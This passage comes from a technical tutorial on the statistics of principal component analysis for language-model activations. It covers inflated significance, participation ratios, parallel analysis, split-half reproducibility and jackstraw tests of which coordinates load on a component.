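| 1,000 | 4.10 | 3.0 | 52% | 1.5 | 19% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 2.0 | 33% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 0.041 | 1.2 | 10% | 5.9 | 74% |

Collecting more inputs fixes the test on inputs but makes the test on coordinates overstate significance even more. A coordinate's built-in correlation with the scores stays around 1/√d however many inputs there are, while the chance correlation assumed in the test, 1/√n, keeps falling. With 100,000 inputs, the largest correlation among 4,096 pure-noise coordinates would be only about 0.07, but it would lie more than 20 standard errors from zero. Chung and Storey designed the jackstraw, a resampling test for loadings, to account for this built-in correlation.

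### A poor direction can give good scores

For the component with λ = 11 and 200 inputs, the estimated direction is about 59 degrees from the true one (the cosine is √0.26, or 0.51). Yet its scores correlate 0.89 with the true scores.

The two figures are compatible because most of the error in the direction is a sum of the inputs' noise vectors, each weighted by that input's score. Noise vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so projecting an input onto this error picks up mainly that input's own noise. This adds an amount roughly proportional to the input's score, which stretches the scores without changing their order much.

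Shen, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *High Dimensional Principal Component Scores and Data Visualization*, prove a related result for very strong components in small samples. Each component's scores are off by a random factor that is the same for every observation. In a scatter plot of the scores, the axis scales are therefore wrong, but the points are in the right places relative to one another.

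In the λ = 11 example, the formulas imply that the scores of held-out inputs also correlate 0.89 with their true values, although their spread is only a third of the in-sample spread. This shrinkage doesn't weaken a test against an outside label, because multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change a correlation. The test does lose some power because the estimated scores are imperfectly correlated with the true ones. If a label correlates 0.30 with the true scores and has no other link to the activations, it will correlate about 0.27 with the estimated scores.

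Loadings are much less reliable. A squared cosine of 0.26 means that 74% of the direction's squared length is error. If the true direction has loadings of equal size on all 4,096 coordinates, about 28% of the estimated loadings will have the wrong sign. A direction concentrated on ten coordinates is estimated more accurately on those coordinates, because each of the ten loadings would be around 12 times as large as the typical error. PCA can therefore support a sound claim about which prompts express a concept even when it is poor evidence about which neurons carry it.

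### Directions built from labels

Building the direction from the labels inflates significance far more than finding it by PCA. Suppose an analyst assigns meaningless labels to two groups of m inputs each, computes the difference between the group means, and compares the groups along that direction with a t-test. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of the activations along their principal directions.

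1. Each group mean has variance λᵢ/m along direction i, so the difference D between the means has variance 2λᵢ/m. The squared length of D is therefore about (2/m)Σλᵢ.
2. When both groups are projected onto D, their means differ by exactly the length of D.
3. D tends to point along directions with high variance. On average, a share λᵢ/Σλᵢ of its squared length lies along direction i, so the variance within each group along D is about Σλᵢ²/Σλᵢ.
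4. The t-statistic divides the difference in means by its standard error:

t ≈ √((2/m)Σλᵢ) / √((2/m)Σλᵢ²/Σλᵢ) = √((Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²)

The quantity under the last square root is the participation ratio, which is the effective number of dimensions. It equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. When the labels are meaningless, t is therefore about the square root of the participation ratio, or about 64 for 4,096 dimensions of equal variance.

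The group size m cancels because a larger sample brings the two group means closer together and shrinks the standard error at the same rate, so a larger sample does not reduce the inflation. The same labels would give a t beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time if they were tested on the first principal component, which is computed without using the labels.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, show the effect with a linear classifier. They drew two samples of 50 from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution and trained the classifier to tell them apart. The samples looked well separated along the classifier's direction. But when they shuffled the labels and retrained the classifier 100 times, the original separation was typical of the results. For a difference-in-means direction in the same setting, the formula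 above gives t ≈ 32.

This refitted test tests the null hypothesis that the two groups have the same distribution. The choice of statistic matters for the narrower question of whether their means differ. In another example, Wei and colleagues compare a normal sample with a heavier-tailed one that has the same mean. The refitted t-statistic correctly rejected the null hypothesis of equal distributions, while the plain difference in means did not reject it. They prove that, for normal data with equal group sizes, the plain difference gives an exact test of equal means even if the groups have different covariances.

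### Participation ratios in real models

Activations in language models vary mostly along a small fraction of the available directions, so t is well below 64. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the participation ratio in four models at decision tokens and content positions. Decision tokens are the control tokens at the end of the prompt, where Reblitz-Richardson looks for the model's choice to refuse or comply. Content positions hold the text of the request. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, also provides measurements from 12-layer GPT-2-type models.

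| Activations | Participation ratio | t expected from meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, decision token | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, decision token | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, decision token (standardised) | 12.8 | 3.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, decision token | 14.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen, Llama and OLMo, content positions | 33 to 40 | 5.7 to 6.3 |
| GPT-2 type, middle layers | about 10 | 3.2 |
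| GPT-2 type, final layer | 70 or more | 8.4 or more |

Even the smallest of these values makes false positives very common. A nominal 5% test on meaningless labels rejects the null about 92% of the time with nine equal dimensions and 99.8% of the time with 15. At content positions, a typical p-value for such labels would be around 10⁻⁸ or smaller.

The table can help judge a published t-statistic when the same data were used to find the direction and to test it. At a decision token, t = 4 is about what random labels would give, whereas t = 20 is well above that. The table is only a rough guide, because the ratio depends on the texts and on how the researcher summarises them. For Llama in a sample of 240 texts, Reblitz-Richardson reports a ratio of 97.3 at the last content token but 26.7 for the mean over content tokens. These ratios correspond to t-values of 9.9 and 5.2.

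Rescaling the coordinates can also change the ratio a lot. Some models have a coordinate with very large values. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's analyses, a single such coordinate carried nearly all the variance, and the raw ratios were 1.0 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama. The difference in means then points along that coordinate whatever the labels are, so a t-test is almost valid, though it tests little besides that coordinate. Standardising every coordinate to the same variance raised the ratios to 39 and 89, and the expected t to 6.2 and 9.4. Standardising is a sensible way to stop one coordinate from dominating, but it gives a label-based direction many more dimensions in which to fit noise.

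Small samples make the participation ratio look too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation for data in which both the inputs and the coordinates are samples from larger populations:

1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of coordinates) + 1/(true ratio)

The middle term drops out if the researcher records every coordinate and wants the ratio only for those coordinates. For OLMo's decision token, correcting for 240 texts raises the ratio from 14.7 to about 15.7, which barely changes t. For Llama's last content token, the same correction raises the ratio from 97.3 to about 164, and t from 9.9 to 12.8.

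The error is greatest in high-dimensional noise. With 100 inputs and 4,096 equal dimensions, the measured ratio would be about 98. Its square root would give t ≈ 10, when the actual value is 64. Chun and colleagues provide a corrected estimator, with a version that adjusts only for the sampling of inputs.

### When the noise is unequal

A participation ratio of 40 among thousands of coordinates also means that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. This breaks the assumption of equal noise behind the PCA formulas. Dey and Lee (2016), in *Asymptotic Properties of Principal Component Analysis and Shrinkage-Bias Adjustment*, replace it with the generalised spiked model, in which the noise variances v can follow almost any bounded distribution below the components of interest. Their results use the function

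ψ(λ) = λ + γλ × average of v/(λ − v)

and its slope

ψ′(λ) = 1 − γ × average of (v/(λ − v))²

where the averages run over all the noise directions. PCA can detect a component if ψ′(λ) is positive. Its sample eigenvalue is then ψ(λ), the squared cosine is λψ′(λ)/ψ(λ), the score correlation is √ψ′(λ), and the shrinkage factor is λ/ψ(λ). Setting every v to 1 gives back the formulas of Lee and colleagues.

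The denominator λ − v explains why unequal noise matters. A noise direction whose variance v is close to λ contributes a very large term, because PCA can easily mix it with the component. A few such directions can add more inflation than thousands of low-variance ones.

For example, suppose n is still 200, d is still 4,096 and the average noise variance is still 1, but a tenth of the directions have a variance of 5.5 and the rest have a variance of 0.5.

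| Quantity | Equal noise | Unequal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold for λ | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| Largest sample eigenvalue in pure noise | 30.5 | 42.1 |
| Score correlation for λ = 11 | 0.89 | 0 (not detectable) |
| Spread of in-sample scores in pure noise | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Spread of held-out scores in pure noise | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Inputs flagged at 5%, using the held-out spread | 72% | 53% |

The component with λ = 11, which gave good scores before, can no longer be distinguished from noise. But the inflation for inputs is smaller, because about three quarters of the first component's squared length lies in the tenth of directions with the highest variance, where new inputs also vary more.

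For a sample eigenvalue of 42.1, the equal-noise formulas would give an estimated λ of about 20.6 and a score correlation of 0.97. An analyst who used them here would wrongly conclude that the scores almost perfectly estimate a real component, when no such component exists.

Dey and Lee measured the error in simulations with 500 samples and 5,000 variables. When noise in neighbouring variables was strongly correlated, which makes the noise variances unequal, the equal-noise formulas overestimated every quantity. In the worst case, where the largest noise variance was about half of λ, the estimated cosine was 64% too high, the score correlation 47% too high and the shrinkage factor 26% too high. Estimates based on the generalised model were still 13%, 11% and 3% too high. An overestimated shrinkage factor means that new scores shrink more than the analyst expects. When the largest noise variance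 was at most 8% of λ, the equal-noise formulas were accurate to within 1%.

An analyst can also measure the shrinkage without modelling the noise, by leaving out one input at a time, rerunning PCA and projecting the omitted input onto the new direction. Lee and colleagues did this with genetic data from 178 people and 100,183 markers. The held-out scores had 0.319 times the spread of the in-sample scores, close to the 0.325 their formula predicted. They had first removed markers strongly correlated with their neighbours, which brought the data closer to the equal-noise model. Neighbouring markers are easy to identify and thin out, but the coordinates of a language model have no comparable order.

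## Checking that the component is more than noise

To test whether a component is more than noise, an analyst has to compare it with the components PCA finds in noise. The usual method is parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965 and Buja and Eyuboglu turned into a permutation method in 1992.

### Parallel analysis

The method compares singular values. The k-th singular value of the centred activation matrix, σₖ, is the square root of the sum of squared scores on component k. In the four-prompt example, σ₁ is √90, or about 9.5. Dobriban and Owen (2019), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, give the classic algorithm:

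1. Centre the columns of X and compute its singular values.
2. Shuffle the entries of each column separately, using a new random order for every column, and recompute the singular values. Do this 19 times.
3. Keep the first component if σ₁ is larger than all 19 shuffled first singular values.
4. If it passes, compare σ₂ with the 19 shuffled second singular values, and so on. Stop at the first failure.

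If the coordinates are independent and the entries within each column are exchangeable, the real matrix is one of 20 equally likely arrangements, so its first singular value is the largest with probability 1/20. This makes step 3 an exact test at the 5% level, but the later comparisons are not guaranteed to be exact.

Each column needs its own shuffle because reordering whole rows would leave every singular value unchanged. In the four-prompt table, one shuffle might reorder coordinate 2 as 5, −3, −3, 1 and coordinate 3 as 0, −3, 4, −1. Every column keeps its variance, but the coordinates no longer rise and fall together. The sum of squared scores on the first component drops from 90 to about 60.

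*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies parallel analysis to the benchmark scores of AI models, using 10,000 shuffles. Even with six benchmarks and only nine models, the first component passes the test with p = 0.0002. An older rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, would have kept the second component too, since its eigenvalue was 1.49. But 5% of the shuffled tables had a second eigenvalue above 1.92, so the second component fails parallel analysis.

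### What shuffling preserves and destroys

Dobriban (2019), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, explains why the method works by writing the data as signal plus noise. Shuffling doesn't change the distribution of the noise if its columns are independent and the entries within each column are exchangeable. It does break up the signal. The signal's sum of squares stays the same, but a pattern that lay along one direction now spreads over many. If a one-component signal has singular value θ, the largest singular value after shuffling is roughly

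θ(1/√n + 1/√d)

With 200 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, that is about 9% of θ. The shuffled matrix therefore behaves almost like pure noise, and its largest singular value estimates the noise level.

Shuffling the columns breaks up the signal only if the component loads on many coordinates. A component that consists of a single coordinate keeps all its variance when that column is shuffled, so parallel analysis can't detect it. The test could therefore miss a single dominant coordinate of the kind Reblitz-Richardson found in language models.

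The result of parallel analysis also depends on the choice of coordinates. If an analyst rotated the activations so that each column held the scores on one component, PCA would find the same singular values, but parallel analysis would keep none of the components, because the new columns are uncorrelated. Parallel analysis tests whether the coordinates are correlated, not whether activations vary more in some directions than in others.

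### How large components hide smaller ones

A very strong component adds a lot of variance to the columns, and that variance remains after they are shuffled. This raises the estimated noise level, so weaker components may fail to exceed it. Dobriban calls this "shadowing".

For example, suppose 200 inputs have 4,096 coordinates each and noise of variance 1, and the first component has a true variance of 10,000, spread evenly over the coordinates. This component adds about 2.4 to the variance of every column, so the shuffled columns have a variance of about 3.4. The largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data is then about 105, compared with 30.5 for noise alone. A second component with λ = 50 has a sample eigenvalue of about 71, so parallel analysis discards it, even though its estimated scores would correlate above 0.99 with the true ones.

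Dobriban and Owen's deterministic version replaces the shuffles with random matrix theory, which it uses to calculate the largest expected noise eigenvalue from the column variances and the aspect ratio. If all the columns have variance v, the prediction is v(1 + √γ)². The answer no longer depends on a random seed, and in their simulations the calculation was 10 to 15 times faster than 20 shuffles. An analyst can add a margin, for example by requiring a singular value 5% above the prediction. But the calculation uses the same inflated column variances, so it doesn't prevent shadowing.

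Dobriban and Owen counter shadowing by subtracting each component from the data once it passes, then recomputing the threshold. In the example above, this returns the threshold to about 30.5, and the second component passes. The process can cascade, with each subtraction lowering the threshold enough for another component to pass, so they propose a stricter variant that keeps a component only if its direction is estimated accurately enough for the subtraction to help.

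They tried all four methods on genetic data from 1,043 people and 9,730 markers.

| Method | Components kept |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis with shuffles | 212 |
| Deterministic version | 122 |
| Deterministic version with subtraction | 1,042 |
| Deterministic version with subtraction and stricter threshold | 4 |

The third method kept every component. Plots of the scores showed clear clusters in at least the first eight components, so the fourth method was probably too strict. Dobriban and Owen think the other three kept far more components than can be estimated well from the data. Anyone who reports that "parallel analysis retained k components" should therefore specify which version they used.

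### Noise that differs between inputs

Shuffling a column mixes entries from different inputs, which is a problem if some inputs are noisier than others. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2026) show in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* that shuffling gives every entry in a column the same average variance. One of their examples is a 500 × 800 matrix of pure noise, with variance 0.1 in half the rows and 0.9 in the other half. Dey and Lee's formulas for unequal noise, with rows and columns swapped, put the largest eigenvalue of this matrix about 39% above that of the shuffled version. Parallel analysis would therefore keep many components when there are none, and in another example with one real component, it kept eleven.

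Activations can have this problem if some prompts or token positions produce much longer vectors than others. Scaling all the vectors to the same length reduces the problem but discards any information in their lengths.

Hong and colleagues instead leave each entry in place and flip its sign with probability one half. The flips scramble any pattern shared across coordinates but leave each entry's noise level unchanged. The rest of the procedure is the same as in parallel analysis. If the analyst keeps the first component only when it is larger than the first component of each of the T flipped matrices, the false positive rate in pure noise is at most 1/(T + 1), so 19 flipped matrices again give a 5% test. In the example with one real component, sign flipping kept exactly one component.

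This guarantee assumes that the noise entries are independent and distributed symmetrically around zero. A coordinate that is usually near zero but occasionally very large and positive violates the symmetry assumption. Hong and colleagues prove that, even without symmetric noise, the method finds the right number of components in large matrices, provided that flipping doesn't change the largest singular value of the noise. The method can still miss weak components when strong ones are present.

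When noise is heavy-tailed, a few huge entries can raise the singular values of the shuffled data and hide weak components. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, proposes replacing each entry with its rank within its column before running parallel analysis. This limits the influence of extreme values, but the test then applies to the components of the ranks, which may differ from those of the original activations.

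### Tests that condition on the other singular values

Choi, Taylor and Tibshirani (2014), in *Selecting the number of principal components*, derive a p-value from a formula, without shuffling. They assume that the data are a fixed signal matrix plus independent normal noise with known variance τ². To test component k, they hold all the other singular values fixed and ask how large σₖ is compared with what noise would produce. Since singular values are in descending order, σₖ must lie between σₖ₊₁ and σₖ₋₁. If only noise remains after removing the first k − 1 components, its density over that interval is proportional to

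g(z) = exp(−z²/2τ²) × zⁿ⁻ᵈ × product over j ≠ k of |z² − σⱼ²|

The p-value is the share of this density above the observed value:

pₖ = (integral of g from σₖ to σₖ₋₁) / (integral of g from σₖ₊₁ to σₖ₋₁)

For the first component, the upper limit is infinity. The formula is for matrices with more rows than columns, but an analyst with fewer inputs than coordinates can transpose the matrix.

With three rows, two columns and τ = 1, the integrals have a simple solution:

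p₁ = (1 + Δ)e^(−Δ), where Δ = (σ₁² − σ₂²)/2

A first component is significant only if it is clearly stronger than the second, so two real components of similar strength can make each other look like noise. For example, if σ₁² is 12 and σ₂² is 2, then Δ = 5 and p₁ = 0.04. If σ₂² is 8 instead, Δ falls to 2 and p₁ rises to 0.41.

Conditioning on the larger singular values matters when testing later components. A simpler test of the kth component removes the first k − 1 singular values and treats the kth as the largest in a fresh noise matrix. But the second- or third-largest singular value of a noise matrix tends to be smaller than the largest value of a fresh one, so this test gives p-values that are too large. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, the conditional p-values were close to uniform at every step where the null hypothesis held.

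The main practical difficulty is that analysts rarely know the noise variance. Choi and colleagues applied the test to the marks of 88 students in five exams. They kept two components when they estimated the variance at 76, and one when they estimated it at 131. In simulations with 50 rows and 10 columns, they estimated the variance from the median singular value. They found the correct number of components in 95% of datasets with no signal, 49% of those with one component and 3% of those with three. A second version of their test has more power, but they couldn't compute it for more than 30 or 40 columns.

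Matsumura and Tachibana (2025), in *Principal component analysis in econometrics*, extend the test to data that aren't normally distributed. They estimate the noise level from the remaining eigenvalues and adjust it for heavy tails. Their guarantee holds only in the limit, as the number of observations grows while the number of columns stays fixed. They checked the method on heavy-tailed data with ten columns, running 1,000 simulations for each setting. At a nominal 5% level, the errors were:

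| Observations | Three true components: kept too many | Three true components: kept too few | Seven true components: kept too many | Seven true components: kept too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.7% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 88.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.8% | 0% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.0% | 0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 6.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |

With three true components, the error rate is still above 5% at 100,000 observations. The simulations also don't quite match the proof, which assumes that the variance in the remaining directions shrinks towards zero. In the simulated data, that variance is 1. For activations, the bigger limitation is that the proof assumes a fixed number of columns, so a table with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred inputs is far outside what it covers.

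### The proportion of variance explained

Papers often report the proportion of variance explained by a component, which is σₖ² divided by the sum of the squared singular values. PCA inflates this proportion for the same reason it inflates the eigenvalue. With 200 inputs, 4,096 coordinates and a component with λ = 11, the sample proportion is about 0.82%, while the true proportion is 0.27%. Pure noise with the same number of inputs and coordinates would give 0.75%.

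Perry, Panigrahi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference on the proportion of variance explained in principal component analysis*, construct confidence intervals for a corrected version of this proportion, which replaces σₖ with the part of it that comes from the signal. They also deal with the use of the same data to choose which components to test. Analysts often plot the singular values in descending order, look for an "elbow" where the curve flattens, and interpret only the components before it, so they test a component only if it already looks strong.

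They start from the conditional density of Choi and colleagues and restrict both integrals to the values of σₖ at which the elbow rule would still have kept component k. In effect, this compares the component only with noise that would also have passed the rule.

In 10,000 simulated datasets with 50 rows, ten columns and five real components, an automatic elbow rule chose which components to keep, and each kept component was given a 90% confidence interval. Intervals corrected for this selection contained the true value at least 90% of the time for each component. Uncorrected intervals contained it less and less often for later components, especially beyond the fifth, where the rule keeps a component only when noise happens to look like signal.

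The p-values showed the same pattern on pure-noise data. Without the correction, they were valid for the first component, which the elbow rule always keeps, but increasingly too small for later ones. An analyst who tests only the first component can therefore ignore the rule. The corrected intervals are wider for later components, particularly when the noise is strong.

The calculation requires a selection rule precise enough to work out which singular values would have led to the same choice. Some rules, such as cross-validation, have no convenient formula. For these, *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (Liu and Panigrahi, 2025) reruns the selection on simulated data and trains a neural network to approximate the resulting distribution.

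### Real activations are never pure noise

Even when all these methods work perfectly, they may reveal little about a language model. The coordinates of a model's internal state are correlated, so the null hypothesis is almost certainly false before anyone collects data.

*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) ran PCA on residual-stream activations from six language models and found that 30 components explained between 40% and 90% of the variance, in spaces of about 5,000 dimensions. If the activations were only independent noise with equal variance in every dimension, 30 components would explain about 0.6% in a very large sample. Noise alone could not plausibly produce the paper's figures, though some of the structure may be uninteresting, because the paper pooled activations from all layers and differences between layers also count as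 variance.

When parallel analysis gives p = 0.001 for a component of such data, the result is evidence against the coordinates being unrelated, which was already implausible for a language model. The component could still reflect prompt length, punctuation or a mixture of several concepts. Collecting more inputs makes a significant result even less informative, because the detection threshold falls and weaker correlations pass it. A non-significant result is more useful, because there is little reason to interpret a component that can't be distinguished from noise.

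### Split-half agreement

It is more useful to check whether another sample of inputs would give the same component. An analyst can split the inputs at random into two halves, run PCA on each, and compute the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions. Prompts made from the same template should go into the same half, since near-copies in both halves would inflate the similarity.

The formulas for a component in equal noise predict the result. Let c be the cosine between each half's direction and the true one. The errors in the two directions are independent and, in thousands of dimensions, nearly perpendicular. The expected cosine between the two estimates is therefore about c × c, or c². For λ = 11, d = 4,096 and 100 inputs per half, γ is 40.96, so

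c² = (1 − 40.96/10²) / (1 + 40.96/10) = 0.59/5.10 ≈ 0.12

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.12 between the components from the two halves of the data is more than seven times as large, so a significance test would easily reject chance. But the angle between the components is still 83 degrees, and their loadings would have little in common.

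Scores computed with the two halves' directions can agree much more closely than the directions' coordinates do. If we use both directions to score a third set of inputs, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 − γ/(λ − 1)².

| Inputs per half | Expected cosine between directions | Expected correlation between scores on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
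| 200 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | >0.99 |

An analyst who wants to interpret loadings should look at the cosine, while the correlation between scores is more relevant to claims about prompts.

For real activations, 0.016 is too low a benchmark for chance. After centring, two independent activations have a typical cosine of about one over the square root of the participation ratio, because both vary mostly along the same few directions. With a participation ratio of 40, that is 0.16, which is more than the 0.12 in the example. It therefore makes more sense to check whether the agreement is close to 1 than whether it is above chance.

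Components can also change sign or order between halves. *Comparison of Canonical Correlation and Partial Least Squares analyses* (2021) compared components from subsamples with those from the full data and found extremely low agreement until it corrected for flipped signs. After the correction, agreement was high only for the first two components, and only in subsamples of 250 or 500. *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity* (2024), a brain-imaging study, used an algorithm to match components of its behavioural and demographic data across 1,000 random splits. In each of two datasets, only the first five components met the lenient standard of a squared correlation of 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45) in at least 95% of splits.

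If two components have nearly equal variances, PCA may mix them differently in each half of the data. The individual directions then differ between halves even though the plane they span is stable, so the analyst should compare the planes.

Splitting also halves the sample, which makes the full-data component look less reproducible than it is. With language models, new inputs are often easy to get, so fresh samples can be drawn instead. *Structural Inference* did this, and it treats stability across tokens as a prerequisite for interpreting components. Where new inputs are scarce, data thinning can also help choose the number of components by dividing each entry of the table into independent parts.

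High agreement doesn't show that a component corresponds to a single real cause. *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis* (2024) tested this with synthetic data whose true sources of variation were known. The chance that a component captured a true source with at least 80% validity was below 20%, however often the component replicated in a second dataset. Components that replicated every time were less likely to match a true source than those that replicated less reliably.

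When several sources affect the same coordinates, the direction of greatest variance is often a mixture of them. For example, if formal prompts in a dataset also tend to be long, PCA may find the same mixture of formality and length in every sample drawn from it.

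## Testing which coordinates or features load on the component

Papers that interpret a component often name the neurons that "drive" it. Correlating each coordinate with the component's scores is a biased test because PCA used that same coordinate to compute the scores. Genomics researchers had this problem when testing which genes drive the main patterns in gene activity. Their solution, the jackstraw, measures how strongly a coordinate correlates with the scores even when it is unrelated to the component.

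### The jackstraw procedure

Chung and Storey (2015), in *Statistical significance of variables driving systematic variation in high-dimensional data*, give the method in eight steps. For an activation matrix with n inputs and d coordinates, they are:

1. Run PCA and keep the scores on the first r components.
2. For every coordinate, compute an F-statistic that measures how well these scores explain its values.
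3. Pick s coordinates at random and shuffle each one separately across the inputs. Leave the other coordinates alone.
4. Rerun PCA on the altered matrix.
5. Compute F-statistics for the s shuffled coordinates only, using the new scores.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 B times, which gives s × B null F-statistics.
7. The p-value of a coordinate is the share of null F-statistics at least as large as its own.
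8. Correct for the number of coordinates tested, for example by limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the coordinates declared significant.

The F-statistic is

F = ((RSS₀ − RSS₁)/r) / (RSS₁/(n − r − 1))

where RSS₀ is the sum of squares of the centred coordinate and RSS₁ is what remains after regressing it on the scores. With one component, this simplifies to (n − 2)ρ²/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the coordinate and the scores.

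In the four-prompt example, coordinate 2 has the values 5, 1, −3 and −3. Its correlation with the scores is 0.95, so F = 20, and the textbook F distribution gives p = 0.047. To apply the jackstraw to this coordinate alone, we can put its values in all 12 distinct orders and rerun PCA each time. Four of the orders give an F of at least 20:

| Order of coordinate 2 | F after rerunning PCA |
|---|---|
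| 5, 1, −3, −3 (original) | 20 |
| 1, −3, −3, 5 | 21.5 |
| 5, −3, −3, 1 | 53 |
| −3, −3, 1, 5 | 405 |

The p-value is therefore 4/12, or 0.33. With so few coordinates, PCA can often find a direction that fits the shuffled values as well as the real ones.

### Why only a few coordinates are shuffled

The jackstraw method is named after a game in which players remove one stick at a time without disturbing the pile. When the number of shuffled coordinates, s, is small, the other coordinates still carry the pattern, so PCA finds almost the same component as before. But PCA also fits the component to the shuffled coordinates, just as it does to real null coordinates. The F-statistics of the shuffled coordinates measure how much correlation this fitting produces.

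Shuffling every coordinate, as parallel analysis does, would destroy the component and measure how well PCA fits pure noise. That gives the wrong null distribution for loadings on a real component. In the equal-noise model, the error in the direction adds (1 − c²)/d to each squared loading on average, where c is the cosine between the estimated and true directions. Multiplying by the sample eigenvalue turns this into a squared correlation, and the ordinary test assumes a squared correlation of 1/n. The ratio simplifies to λ²/(λ − 1)². For a coordinate that plays no part in the component, correlations with the scores are therefore spread out by a factor of

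λ/(λ − 1)

compared with what the ordinary test assumes, provided PCA can detect the component.

For λ = 11, the factor is 1.1 for any number of inputs. In pure noise, it would be 1.2 with 200 inputs and 5.9 with 100,000. With 100,000 inputs, an analyst who shuffled everything would therefore require a correlation of about 0.037 for significance at the 5% level, although 0.007 is enough.

Chung and Storey describe a trade-off between s, the number of coordinates shuffled at a time, and B, the number of PCA runs. Shuffling one coordinate at a time gives the most accurate p-values, but generating 10,000 null statistics then takes 10,000 runs, compared with 100 runs when shuffling 100 at a time. A larger s removes more of the pattern and gives PCA more noise to fit, which makes both the null F-statistics and the p-values slightly too large.

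The number of null statistics also limits how small a p-value can be. According to its manual (Chung, Storey and colleagues, 2026), the R package *jackstraw* sets s to about 10% of the variables by default and chooses B so that there are ten null statistics per variable. With 4,096 coordinates, that makes 40,960 null statistics, and the smallest p-value above zero is 0.000024. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, requires a p-value of at most 0.000012. A coordinate can pass only if its F exceeds every null statistic, which gives p = 0 under the formula in step 7. Adding 1 to the count and to the total, as in an ordinary permutation test, removes these zeros, but the analyst then needs about 20 null statistics per coordinate for any coordinate to pass.

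Yang, Hoadley and colleagues (2021), in *Jackstraw Inference for AJIVE Data Integration*, adapt the jackstraw to a method that finds components shared by several data tables. They recommend Bonferroni with at least ten reruns per variable, shuffling as few as one variable each time. With only ten reruns, this has the same problem. They also tried a shortcut that skips step 4 and compares the shuffled variables with the original scores. For 20,249 genes, it cut the estimated computing time from 607,470 minutes (about 14 months) without parallel processing to 30 minutes. More than 95% of the significant variables stayed the same.

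That agreement is reassuring only for strong components, where λ/(λ − 1) is close to 1. Without step 4, the shuffled variables no longer influence the scores, so the shortcut is an ordinary permutation test that doesn't correct for double dipping. The shortcut would be a poor choice for a component that barely stands out from noise.

### Evidence from simulations and yeast genes

Chung and Storey simulated 16 scenarios, with 500 datasets in each. The underlying pattern was either a step or a sine wave, and the non-null coefficients either had a fixed size or were drawn from a uniform distribution. Each dataset had 1,000 or 5,000 variables, of which 75% or 95% were null.

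In each dataset, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checked whether the p-values of the null variables were skewed towards zero rather than spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checked whether the 500 resulting p-values were evenly spread. A very small p-value from this "double" test means the procedure overstates significance.

The main scenario had 1,000 variables, 20 observations and 95% null variables. The double test gave a p-value of 9.71 × 10⁻¹⁹⁶ for the ordinary F-test and 0.502 for the jackstraw. In all 16 scenarios, the ordinary test overstated significance and the jackstraw did not. The jackstraw's p-values became more conservative as s rose from 5% to 25% of the variables.

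The figure of 10⁻¹⁹⁶ is strong evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't measure the bias's size. With 475,000 null p-values, even a very slight distortion is detectable. The 50 non-null variables in this scenario give the component a λ of about 17.7, so correlations are inflated by a factor of about 1.06. A nominal 5% test would then reject roughly 6.5% of true nulls. The ordinary test does much worse when the component is weak.

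The jackstraw can also test one component while adjusting for others. Chung and Storey simulated two components and tested the first, including the second in both regressions used for the F-statistic. The double test gave p-values of 8.73 × 10⁻²⁰ for the ordinary test and 0.352 for the jackstraw. In another simulation with five true components, the jackstraw remained valid when they set r, the assumed number of components, to 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. They still advise choosing the larger number when in doubt, because leaving out a real component makes the regression errors depend on one another.

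They then applied the method to 5,981 yeast genes, measured every 30 minutes in cells that were dividing in step. They removed one faulty measurement, leaving 13 time points. The first two components explained 48% of the variance and resembled the cell cycle. Using the jackstraw at a false discovery rate of 1%, they linked 2,998 genes to these two components. When they tested each component separately, 1,666 genes were significant for the first and 984 for the second.

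This is strong evidence that many genes share the two patterns. The jackstraw doesn't test whether the patterns represent the cell cycle; that interpretation comes from the plotted components. Shuffling the time points also assumes that a gene's noise doesn't drift over time. If the noise does drift, an unrelated gene could follow a smooth component more closely than its shuffled copies would.

### Leaving the coordinate out

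A simpler approach is to compute the component without the coordinate of interest, then test that coordinate against the resulting scores. For a single coordinate chosen in advance, this gives a valid p-value if the coordinate is independent of the others under the null hypothesis.

Testing every coordinate this way is less reliable. In the supplement to their 2013 preprint, Chung and Storey divided the variables into sets of size s and tested each set against components computed from all the others. Each p-value should have been valid on its own, but the procedure failed the double test in the same simulations, and the bias grew with s. They suspect the p-values depend on one another because the components for any two sets are computed from mostly the same variables, but they did not test this.

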